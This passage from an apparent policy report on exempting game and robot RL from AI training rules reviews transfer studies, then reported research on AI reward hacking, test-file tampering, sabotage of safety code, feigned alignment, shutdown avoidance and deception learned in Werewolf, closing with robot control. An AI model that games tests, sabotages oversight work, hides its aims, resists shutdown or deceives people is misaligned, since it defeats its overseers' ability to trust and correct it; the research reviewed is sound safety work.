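Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, directly compared training on games, mathematics and programming. They trained three versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the same RL method, learning rate and batch size. One version trained on 100 games, including mazes, arcade games and survival games, all drawn as grids of text characters. Another trained on 100 hard mathematics problems, and the third on 100 programming problems. The game version played about 102,000 episodes, and its average score on new instances of the same games rose from 0.01 to 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1.

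The team then gave all three versions, along with the untrained model, 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Each model had three attempts at every problem. The untrained model got 56.0% right, the version trained on code 59.0%, the version trained on mathematics 62.3% and the version trained on games 63.5%.

The games version's lead over the mathematics version is fragile. The models could use about 32,000 tokens per answer in these tests. The mathematics version did better with limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three attempts is right, the mathematics version is slightly ahead even at 32,000 tokens, 74.7% to 74.2%. Each version was also trained only once, so the games version's 1.2-point lead might disappear if someone repeated the experiment.

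The design may also have favoured games. The mathematics version was trained on the same 100 problems throughout, while the games kept producing new situations. Its reward rose quickly and then levelled off. Training on thousands of mathematics problems would be closer to what developers do, and might have led to a higher score.

Game training clearly improved the model at these puzzles, though. The model scored 7.4 points higher than the untrained one, a gain much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of problems. In a test with shorter answers, it gained 9.6 points on the puzzles that Reasoning Gym doesn't classify as games. Part of the improvement may come from conciseness, since the untrained model ran out of space in 22.6% of its answers and the game-trained one in only 6.5%. Training on mathematics and code also made the model more concise, so conciseness alone can't explain the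 differences between the three.

Game training left Qwen3.5-4B's score on actual mathematics competitions almost unchanged, at 78.6% before and 78.4% after. The model was already good at those competitions, which suggests that games helped little where earlier training had been thorough.

### Planning, online shopping and software repair

A tool-only regime is concerned with agents that can carry out long tasks. Few of these studies tested that ability, and a model that scores higher on mathematics is not necessarily better at acting on its own.

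The training experiment in *lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closest. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for up to 200 updates on one of two simple games. The games were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and a version of Tetris on a four-by-four board. It then tested the model on several other kinds of task, including Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking three blocks in a given order, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates in per cent.

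| Test | Untrained | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, written as lists | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
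| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The Blocksworld rows show results for the same puzzles written as lists, grids and sentences. After training on Sokoban, the model's score rose for lists and grids but stayed the same for sentences. A general improvement in planning should have raised all three scores, so the model seems to have become better at reading layouts made of symbols, like a Sokoban board.

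The WebShop score more than doubled after training on Sokoban, but most of that improvement probably came from practice with the prompt's required format rather than from greater agency. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before each action. Without that requirement, the untrained model's success rate rose from 7.0% to 37.9%, and two versions trained on Sokoban scored 41.8% and 43.8%. Changing the prompt therefore helped the untrained model far more than training on Sokoban did, and with 256 test cases, the remaining difference of four to six points could be chance.

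Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on 100 games and then tested it on software repair, which resembles paid work more than any other test in these studies. The model had up to 50 turns to fix a real program. After the game training, its success rate fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set of tasks and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another. Neither change is large enough to establish an effect.

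### New abilities or old ones brought out

Game training can raise a model's score by teaching it something new or by getting it to use an ability it already had. Several results suggest the second.

In SPIRAL, the Qwen3 base model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against a version of Gemini before training and 97.6% after training only on tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has no dice and no decisions about when to stop rolling, so the base model was probably failing to give valid moves. The ordinary instruction-tuned model also won 97.6%, without SPIRAL training. Across six games, it won 57.6% on average, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on three games. For a base model, much of the benefit of training on games therefore resembles the benefit of ordinary instruction training.

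The largest gain in *Play to Generalize* was on the questions about scenes of simple objects, where the score rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Three versions of the same model that other teams had trained on ordinary reasoning problems scored between 79% and 83%. Many kinds of reasoning practice, including games, apparently bring out that ability.

The way a game is presented can also greatly change a model's score. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on Craftax, a long survival game, without any training. The model earned 0.3% of the maximum reward when it read the game's original text descriptions and 11.4% when it read the same world as a grid of characters. A regulator who tested a model in only one format could mistake a change in how well it reads that format for a change in what it can do.

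In the control experiment, training on Snake with random labels produced almost no improvement, so practice in the required format was not enough. The model had to be rewarded for good moves. It may still have been learning to use abilities it already had, since rewarding good moves also encourages careful thinking.

Game training can still do harm if it only brings out an ability the model already had, because anyone who uses the finished agent gets the benefit whether or not the ability is new. But exempting games adds less risk if instruction training or a better prompt can bring out the same ability, because a ban on game training would not stop people from getting it.

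The models in these five game-training studies were also small, with at most eight billion weights, and most came from the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with the lowest average in the SPIRAL experiment and still gained only two points, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. The leading models of 2026 have had far more RL on reasoning than any of these, which suggests they would gain less from simple games. But developers could give them much harder games and far more practice. The published experiments don't show which difference would matter more.

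The choice of tests is another reason for doubt. Six of the eight tests in *SPIRAL* and most of those in *STRATAGEM* are in mathematics, which is easy to mark but is also the subject where reasoning habits are most likely to help. *GlyphBench* used a wider range of tests and found mixed results. Training on games improved performance on puzzles, made no difference in competition mathematics, and had inconclusive effects on software repair.

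### What games add to ordinary reasoning training

Games have so far worked as a substitute for mathematics problems in improving a general model's reasoning, but they are not clearly better. Game training was slightly ahead in two direct comparisons, by 0.5 points in Xie and colleagues' mathematics tests and 1.2 points in *GlyphBench*, but neither lead is secure.

Games have a practical advantage over mathematics problems, which need someone to write them and check the answers. A game generates its own positions and scores, and in self-play the difficulty rises with the player's skill. A developer who had run out of good mathematics problems could continue training with games.

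Games also give a model practice at long sequences of actions, which single-answer problems do not. In a further experiment in *lmgame-Bench*, a model trained only on school mathematics hardly improved at Sokoban, Tetris or Blocksworld, so the skill that carried over from Sokoban to Blocksworld came from the game. The most important question for a tool-only regime is whether this kind of practice helps a model with office work or software. The WebShop and software-repair results give little sign that it does in models trained on small games.

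This makes it hard to justify exempting all games when the model being trained is a general one. Training such a model with RL on tic-tac-toe has similar effects to training it on mathematics, so a regime that restricts the mathematics would have no consistent reason to exempt tic-tac-toe, and one that permits the mathematics would lose little by permitting tic-tac-toe too. Larger and more varied games need separate consideration, because some developers use them specifically to build general agents.

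### General models built to play many games

In November 2025, Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, the company's general model. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SIMA 2* as a generalist agent for virtual worlds. A person can tell it in plain language what to do in a three-dimensional game, and it acts by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 came much closer to human performance than the first SIMA and could also act in games it had not trained on. In a new world, Gemini can set it tasks and score its attempts, so it keeps learning without people writing the rewards.

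DeepMind also said that SIMA 2 kept Gemini's core reasoning ability. This is a weaker result than those reported for small models, because it means only that game training did little damage, not that it improved Gemini at other work. The company presents virtual worlds as a step towards agents that act in the physical world.

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) has a stated goal closer to office work. Its developers trained a general model on more than 500 billion tokens of game recordings, recordings of other AI agents at work, and images with text. The model plays every game with ordinary keyboard and mouse actions instead of commands specific to that game. They report twice the previous best success rate in Minecraft and nearly human-level results in web games the model had not seen. In first-person shooting games, it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, the leading general models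 of the time.

Game-TARS's developers conclude that simple actions of this kind, combined with very large amounts of training, are a promising path to "generalist computer-use agents". The model already has the right interface for general computer use. However, its main results are all from games, and skill at an unfamiliar web game is only indirect evidence that a model can do office tasks such as filing expenses.

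Game-TARS also received much more training than the models in the tic-tac-toe and Snake experiments. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on 500 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for every billion weights. A model with more than about 3.3 billion weights would exceed the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft agreement during this stage alone. Stratagem's 30 hours of processor time amount to at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a limit on computation would cover that stage only if it also counted the model's earlier training. Game-TARS's training on the 500 billion tokens was continued pretraining, not RL, so, as with Gato, a rule that covered only RL could miss most of the training that made it a general game player.

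General models also keep getting better at games without special training. In one trial by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in Craftax, using the character grid and a system of written notes and guidance. The best average for a version of GPT-5.6 with the same aids was 15.8%. A single trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers who want a capable game-playing agent may increasingly be able to start from a general model instead of training one on games.

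## Whether bad habits learned in narrow environments spread

The experiments with Snake, tic-tac-toe and other games measured skill, or how well a model does a task. Training can also change a model's disposition, or what it tends to pursue and how. Skill and disposition can transfer separately. Training on a game might make a model no better at office work but more willing to cheat at it.

### Two agents that learned the wrong thing

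In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an RL agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

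This is reward hacking: earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps along the way that is supposed to make learning easier. Such a bonus is safe if moving from situation s to situation s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a fixed measure of progress and γ is the discount factor. A loop brings Φ back to its starting value, so apart from the small effect of discounting, the bonuses around it cancel out. In CoastRunners the targets came back, and every circle paid again.

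The second agent had a correct reward and still learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game of running and jumping towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Only the coin had ever earned a reward, but running right had led to it in training and was apparently easier to learn.

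Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new setting stays capable but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for in training. Another of their agents was trained in mazes where keys were scarce and was rewarded for opening chests. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

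The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among several closely related names for the same weakness, although the boat needed a better reward and the CoinRun agent needed more varied training. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels helped the CoinRun agent greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins throughout the level.

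An agent's score can suggest partial success at a goal the agent isn't pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a coin often happens to lie on the route. The researchers could tell that the trained agent wasn't looking for the coin because they saw it run right past.

In both cases, the harm stayed inside the game. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of the game, but treated it as an example of a general problem with RL. The boat agent could only operate the game's controls, and its network had learned nothing about rules, other people or cheating that could have carried over to a different task.

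### The boat race with a language model

A general model can learn the same trick. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boat race into a small grid of text characters. The model earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score, not used in training, measures progress round the track. They used RL to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and all four learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward this way, but their hidden scores ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models had done badly on both measures before training, so RL produced the gap.

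The prompt gave the grid and the possible moves but didn't mention laps. In a separate test without RL, telling a much larger Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A version of that model trained to reason at length scored 48 without being told, so it was possible to guess the track's purpose. Still, a model isn't clearly cheating if it doesn't complete laps that nobody told it to complete, and this matters for whether the habit spreads.

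Çağatan and Zhao show that a game can teach a general model to hack rewards, but not that the model then does so on work tasks. They leave tests of transfer to coding and tool-using agents for future work.

### Harmless tricks and wider misbehaviour

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether bad habits spread. They collected about a thousand short examples in which a user sets a task and explains how the answer will be graded, and the assistant gives an answer that meets the grading criteria without doing what the user wanted. The tasks were harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They then trained GPT-4.1 and three smaller models to imitate these answers.

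The trained models exploited new grading schemes too, and when they could choose a grader, they preferred a less knowledgeable one. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It gave misaligned answers (harmful or hostile to people) to about 12% of a standard set of open-ended questions, and it tried to avoid being shut down in about 22% of responses in another test. The smaller models showed less of this behavior.

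Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. They first described it in models trained to write insecure code without warning the user.

*School of Reward Hacks* used imitation, which shows the model exactly what to write. RL supplies only a number, but in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), RL that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject also produced broad misalignment. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. The paper suggests that training may draw on something already present in the model. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about dishonest people, and shifting it towards that kind of character may be easier than teaching it each bad act separately. The boat agent started from random weights, so it had no such character to shift towards.

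### Cheating in Anthropic's own training environments

The most realistic evidence comes from MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They chose coding environments from the company's real training that they knew a model could cheat in. They told a pretrained model about the exploits, either in its prompts or through made-up documents added to its earlier training. They then used RL to reward the model for passing the tests, whether it solved the problem or cheated.

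Once the model had learned to cheat, it got worse on every test of wider misbehaviour, though nothing had rewarded that. When the team asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

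The team then added a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The actions and the reward were the same, so the difference must have come from what the prompt implied about the actions. A model that cheats against its user's wishes gets practice at acting against people's wishes in general, which it doesn't get if the user has allowed the exploit.

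This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that it works only when the instruction fits the unwanted behaviour. The instruction brings the model's behaviour closer to what the training rewards, so training presumably has less to change in the model. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions work better when they bring out more of the behaviour before training.

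Inoculation can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even when the two prompts had opposite meanings. Misbehaviour was rarer when the models had learned from their own answers, as they do in RL, but didn't disappear.

Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead. A regulator who tested a game-trained model only with ordinary questions could miss a bad habit that appears in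 situations resembling the game.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result on open models have had mixed success. In one set of experiments, the models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misbehaviour varied a lot between models and between runs. In another, two large models learned many different exploits through RL alone, without being told about them. They also cheated on unfamiliar coding tasks but showed essentially no wider misbehaviour. Cheating therefore seems to spread to similar tasks more readily than it leads to wider misbehaviour.

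It's hard to tell why Anthropic's model was worse. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that the company's study used closed models and gave few details of the training. Their own work shows that a trend found in one environment can reverse in another. They trained 11 open models by RL in three simulated chat settings, where some users rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

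*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a case of a model carrying bad habits from a game into ordinary work. It uses the Countdown numbers game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game was put into two program files, one with the problem and one with the test that checks the answer. The model could edit both, so it could solve the problem or tamper with the files.

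Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by RL, and only two learned to cheat. They then had the others imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and trained them by RL again. Several now learned to cheat, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did so on 96% of problems by the end. The cheating also carried over when the researchers gave trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. For example, a model might copy the expected answers from the visible tests without writing a general solution.

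The habit did spread from a game to programming work, but not far, since the programming tests used the same kind of layout as the game. The loophole was in the files, not in the arithmetic, so there would have been little to exploit if software outside the model's reach had checked whether the numbers added up. An exemption for games could still cover the version with the loophole, because Countdown is a game by any ordinary definition.

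### Games that reward deception

The cheating in CoastRunners was an unintended result of the scoring. RL on Werewolf, however, can reward deception even when the scoring works as intended, because some players have secret roles and win by misleading the others.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on Werewolf, Avalon and similar games of hidden roles. Rewarding only wins and losses gave unstable results, because a win depends on much more than one player's messages. Rewards for particular social skills worked better. In one task, the model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and tries to get the others to vote against an innocent player. Training increased the share of votes against the Minion's target in all five models, by between 2.1% and 28.7%.

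Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy for the villagers in nine-player Werewolf. It won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine other models. Villagers win by exposing the werewolves, so much of what a model learns in these games is how to detect lies and persuade others of the truth. The team calls the ability to influence others "dual-use", since the same training could produce an agent that manipulates people. They tested how well the models played, including against new opponents, but not whether the models became less honest outside the games.

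Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model trained to deceive in Werewolf, Diplomacy or any similar game goes on to deceive people elsewhere. This has not been demonstrated, and there is no good evidence against it.

Two related studies give indirect evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and misaligned behaviour increased in nine cases out of ten. However, the study measured this only on the kinds of task used in training. In *Four Bridges* (2026), leading models played a new game that gives one player a reason to mislead another. Every model deceived, at rates from 6% to 100%. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed in other settings, also reduced deception in the game. Dishonesty learned in a game might likewise carry over to other settings, but the study didn't test this.

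*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) argues that methods for building trust and manipulating beliefs in games transfer directly to fraud and disinformation. The paper presents no experiment of its own, and its argument is mainly about people reusing these methods, so it could be right even if no game-trained model ever lied outside its game.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by training one copy of a general model on Werewolf and another on an equally demanding game without deception, then comparing the two copies' honesty in ordinary work. Given Dubiński and colleagues' results, it would also be worth testing situations that resemble Werewolf, such as a meeting where people with private information vote on a proposal.

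### How far the coding results apply to games

Most of the evidence for spread comes from coding or written tasks, so applying it to games is an inference, but there are good reasons to make it. RL on a game changes the same weights that a general model uses for everything else, and Çağatan and Zhao's models learned to hack a game's reward without any example to copy. Emergent misalignment has appeared after training on recipes, poems and wrong answers, as well as code. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that misaligned examples making up 1% of the training data were enough to bring out dishonest behaviour.

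The best reason to doubt that bad habits spread from games is that a game may work like an inoculation prompt. A Werewolf player who lies is doing what the rules allow, and a language model has learned this from text about games. If permission to cheat at coding tasks keeps cheating from becoming a general habit, the rules of Werewolf might do the same for lying. This would not protect against reward hacking of the kind seen in CoastRunners, where the exploit defeats the purpose of the game and no rule explicitly allows it. Permission is not complete protection in coding either, since some misbehaviour remained or came back when a prompt resembled the training.

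Games also tend to be less like paid work than coding environments are, and the 2026 experiments suggest that cheating spreads mostly to similar tasks. A model that learns to circle for points in a racing game may have few chances to do anything similar in an office. This is less reassuring for a game that has an inbox and simulated colleagues, or one that lets the model edit its own score. Many board games leave little room for reward hacking, because they reward only winning and the program enforces the rules.

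An agent trained from scratch on one game can act only through the game's interface, so any bad habit it learns stays in the game, which supports exempting it. With a general model, a regulator can infer little from the label "game" about which habits the training will reinforce. The regulator would learn more by asking whether the model can get its reward without doing the task, whether the reward depends on misleading someone, and whether the developer has tested the model's honesty outside the game.

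## Robot training and the move to general models

Roboticists now train robots in two main ways. In the sim-to-real approach, a small controller learns a single skill from scratch, such as walking, grasping or flying. In the other approach, developers teach a general model to produce robot actions. An exemption for "robotics" would cover both, although its defenders usually have the first in mind.

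### From simulation to hardware

No simulator copies a robot exactly. Real motors are a little stronger or weaker than their specifications, floors vary in friction, and commands take milliseconds to reach a joint. ANYmal's training allowed for such differences by varying the ground's friction and adding noise to the measurements.

Roboticists call this method domain randomisation. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain quantity and draw new values for every simulated robot. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average

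E_ξ[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where ξ is one draw of friction, mass, motor strength, delay and so on, and the sum is the discounted reward the policy earns under that draw. A policy that walks well at only one level of friction gets a poor average. If the physical robot falls somewhere inside the ranges, it is just one more variation.

Delay matters most for fast machines. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds. If its position estimate is that old and training never included a delay, the policy will steer towards a gate as if the drone were still 0.8 metres back. Policies trained with varied delays tend to turn earlier and correct less sharply. But a policy trained on a very wide range of conditions, such as surfaces from ice to rubber, tends to move cautiously.

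The humanoid-robot company Figure used this method for walking. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how one network learned to control thousands of simulated robots, each with different physical parameters, as they tripped, slipped and were shoved. The company reports that the policy then worked on its physical robots without further tuning.

The best-known case with measured results is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. In 2023 it raced three human champions round a course of seven gates, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest lap. Eight of its ten defeats followed collisions with a gate or the other drone. Its policy had two layers of 128 units, or roughly 20,000 weights, and took under an hour to train with PPO on one workstation. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone, measured how its real motion and position estimates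 differed from the simulator's, and added those differences to the simulation for a further round of training, instead of relying only on guessed ranges. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using one forward-facing camera, beat three former champions of the Drone Racing League in a knockout contest.

Training of this kind now takes much less compute. A motion tracker is a controller that makes a humanoid copy recorded human movements with its whole body. SONIC, a leading motion tracker, took seven days to train on 128 GPUs. *SuperMimic* (2026) reports a higher score after three hours on one GPU. On a set of 129,514 motions, SONIC failed 179, while a version of SuperMimic that trained for 9.8 hours on two GPUs failed none. Those counts almost certainly come from simulation, although the policy also ran on a physical Unitree G1, a widely used humanoid.

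At 10¹⁴ operations a second per card, SONIC's training took about 8 × 10²¹ operations, just under the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. SuperMimic's three hours of training come to about 10¹⁹, even assuming ten times that speed. Two controllers that do the same job therefore differ by a factor of about 800 on the measure that a computation limit would use. The individual developer of *nanoG1* reports training a basic walking policy for the simulated G1 from scratch in 58.9 seconds on one GPU, which strengthens the argument that a rule covering such training would be hard to enforce.

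### A general model learns to fold laundry

The company Physical Intelligence trains robots to fold clothes, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Its system from November 2025, described in *π∗0.6* (2025), is a vision-language-action model that improves through its own practice. The training runs as follows:

1. Developers take a general model with about four billion weights that already answers questions about pictures. They attach a smaller network, the action expert, which turns the model's internal state into short sequences of arm movements.
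2. People steer robots by remote control through many tasks, and the model learns to predict their movements from the camera images and a written instruction. For a single task, a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* puts the number of demonstrations in the hundreds.
3. The robot then attempts the tasks itself. A person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people record whether each attempt succeeded.
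4. A second network, the value function, learns from these recordings to estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done.
5. Software uses the estimates to label each stretch of behaviour as better or worse than expected.
6. The model trains on all the recordings again, with the label as an extra input. At work, it always receives the label for "better".

The reward is −1 for every step until success, with a large penalty for failure. The value V of a situation is therefore minus the expected number of steps remaining, apart from the risk of failure. For a stretch of n steps, the advantage is

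A = −n + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function estimates that 300 steps remain just before the robot turns a shirt over and 220 remain just after, and the turn takes 50 steps. Then A = −50 − 220 + 300 = 30. The robot took 30 fewer steps than estimated, so the stretch gets the better label.

In the last step, the model only imitates labelled recordings, and the update uses no reward. But the procedure as a whole makes actions that led to higher reward more likely, so it is RL by any definition based on its effect. A law that defined RL by listing algorithms such as PPO could fail to cover it.

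The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry. For that task and for making espresso, adding the robot's own practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, imitation had already brought the success rate close to the maximum, and practice mainly made the robot faster.

Google DeepMind released a larger system of this type, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task. Without the baseline, we can't tell how often the robot succeeds, since a 100% increase could mean going from 5% to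 10%.

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took, so it is hard to compare this with a human worker's performance. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

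### A general model above, a controller below

The Mercedes-Benz robot ran two models. Gemini Robotics ER (short for "embodied reasoning") followed the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July version of this arrangement. The higher-level model talks to people, works out the steps of a task that may last several minutes, passes them to the vision-language-action model and checks whether each has worked.

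Speed is one reason for using layers. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, estimates that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright. The language models tested could give one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the robot would miss between 200 and 400 corrections while waiting for the next command. A walking controller with a few hundred thousand weights can easily keep up.

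Berman and colleagues had twelve general models control simulated robots at different levels. For legged robots, they paused the simulation while a model worked out its next move, so that slow responses would not decide the outcome.

| What the general model controlled | Result |
|---|---|
| A humanoid's joints, to stand up from the floor | no model succeeded |
| A robot arm's movements, one at a time, in kitchen tasks | 0 to 5.5% success |
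| The same arm, with a cursor showing the distance to objects | best model rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks |
| A four-legged robot's speed and direction, with a trained walking controller underneath | best model averaged 54 out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks |

The models also supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, by accepting, changing or replacing its proposed arm movements. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse with every supervisor than it did alone, because the supervisors overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself, the strongest supervisors sometimes succeeded.

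Other teams found the same division of labour. In tests reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose positions for a robot's hand, and a standard geometric method worked out the joint angles. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When Astra controlled a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds. Astra and π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, together succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of a robot benchmark (*Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées*, Le Fil Robotique, 2026).

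The boundary between the layers can shift. DeepMind's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but Gemini Robotics 2 controls it "from feet to fingertips", in Parada's words. A version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

A general model can also make the lower layer. Berman and colleagues gave general models four hours, a graphics card and PPO to write a reward function and train controllers for legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the most competent controllers. In simpler tests, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better by writing a controller as ordinary code than by training one. A company with a general model may therefore no longer need a robotics team to get a basic controller.

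### Language models in control of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the broadest recent test of general models as robot operators. It put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a washing machine.

Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and task details. Because the model's weights never changed, a rule about training would not cover this kind of learning, even though it produced a model that could operate a robot.

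OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at three tasks: playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. A separate controller probably kept the G1 upright, given how badly language models balanced a humanoid in Berman and colleagues' tests.

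The failures were in handling objects. Across 90 dishwasher episodes, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models did best on tasks where the hard part was working out an answer, such as a sum, and worst where the hard part was gripping something slippery or soft.

Results on physical robots are also improving quickly. The company XDOF tests models on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 valid attempts.

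Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one index. In November, language models took first and second place, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Specialized systems can still win on the tasks they were built for, as the *OmniAct* policy did against GPT-6 Astra, though that comparison predates GPT-6.2.

These results undermine the claim that robotics is a separate domain, at least for general models. Developers who improve a model's reasoning, programming and vision for office work now also make it a better robot operator. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI had shown Astra building three-dimensional designs of a house and a car transmission on a computer. People then wondered whether the same spatial skill would work on a robot, and within two weeks of the release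 an OpenAI employee had the model painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

### Transfer in each direction

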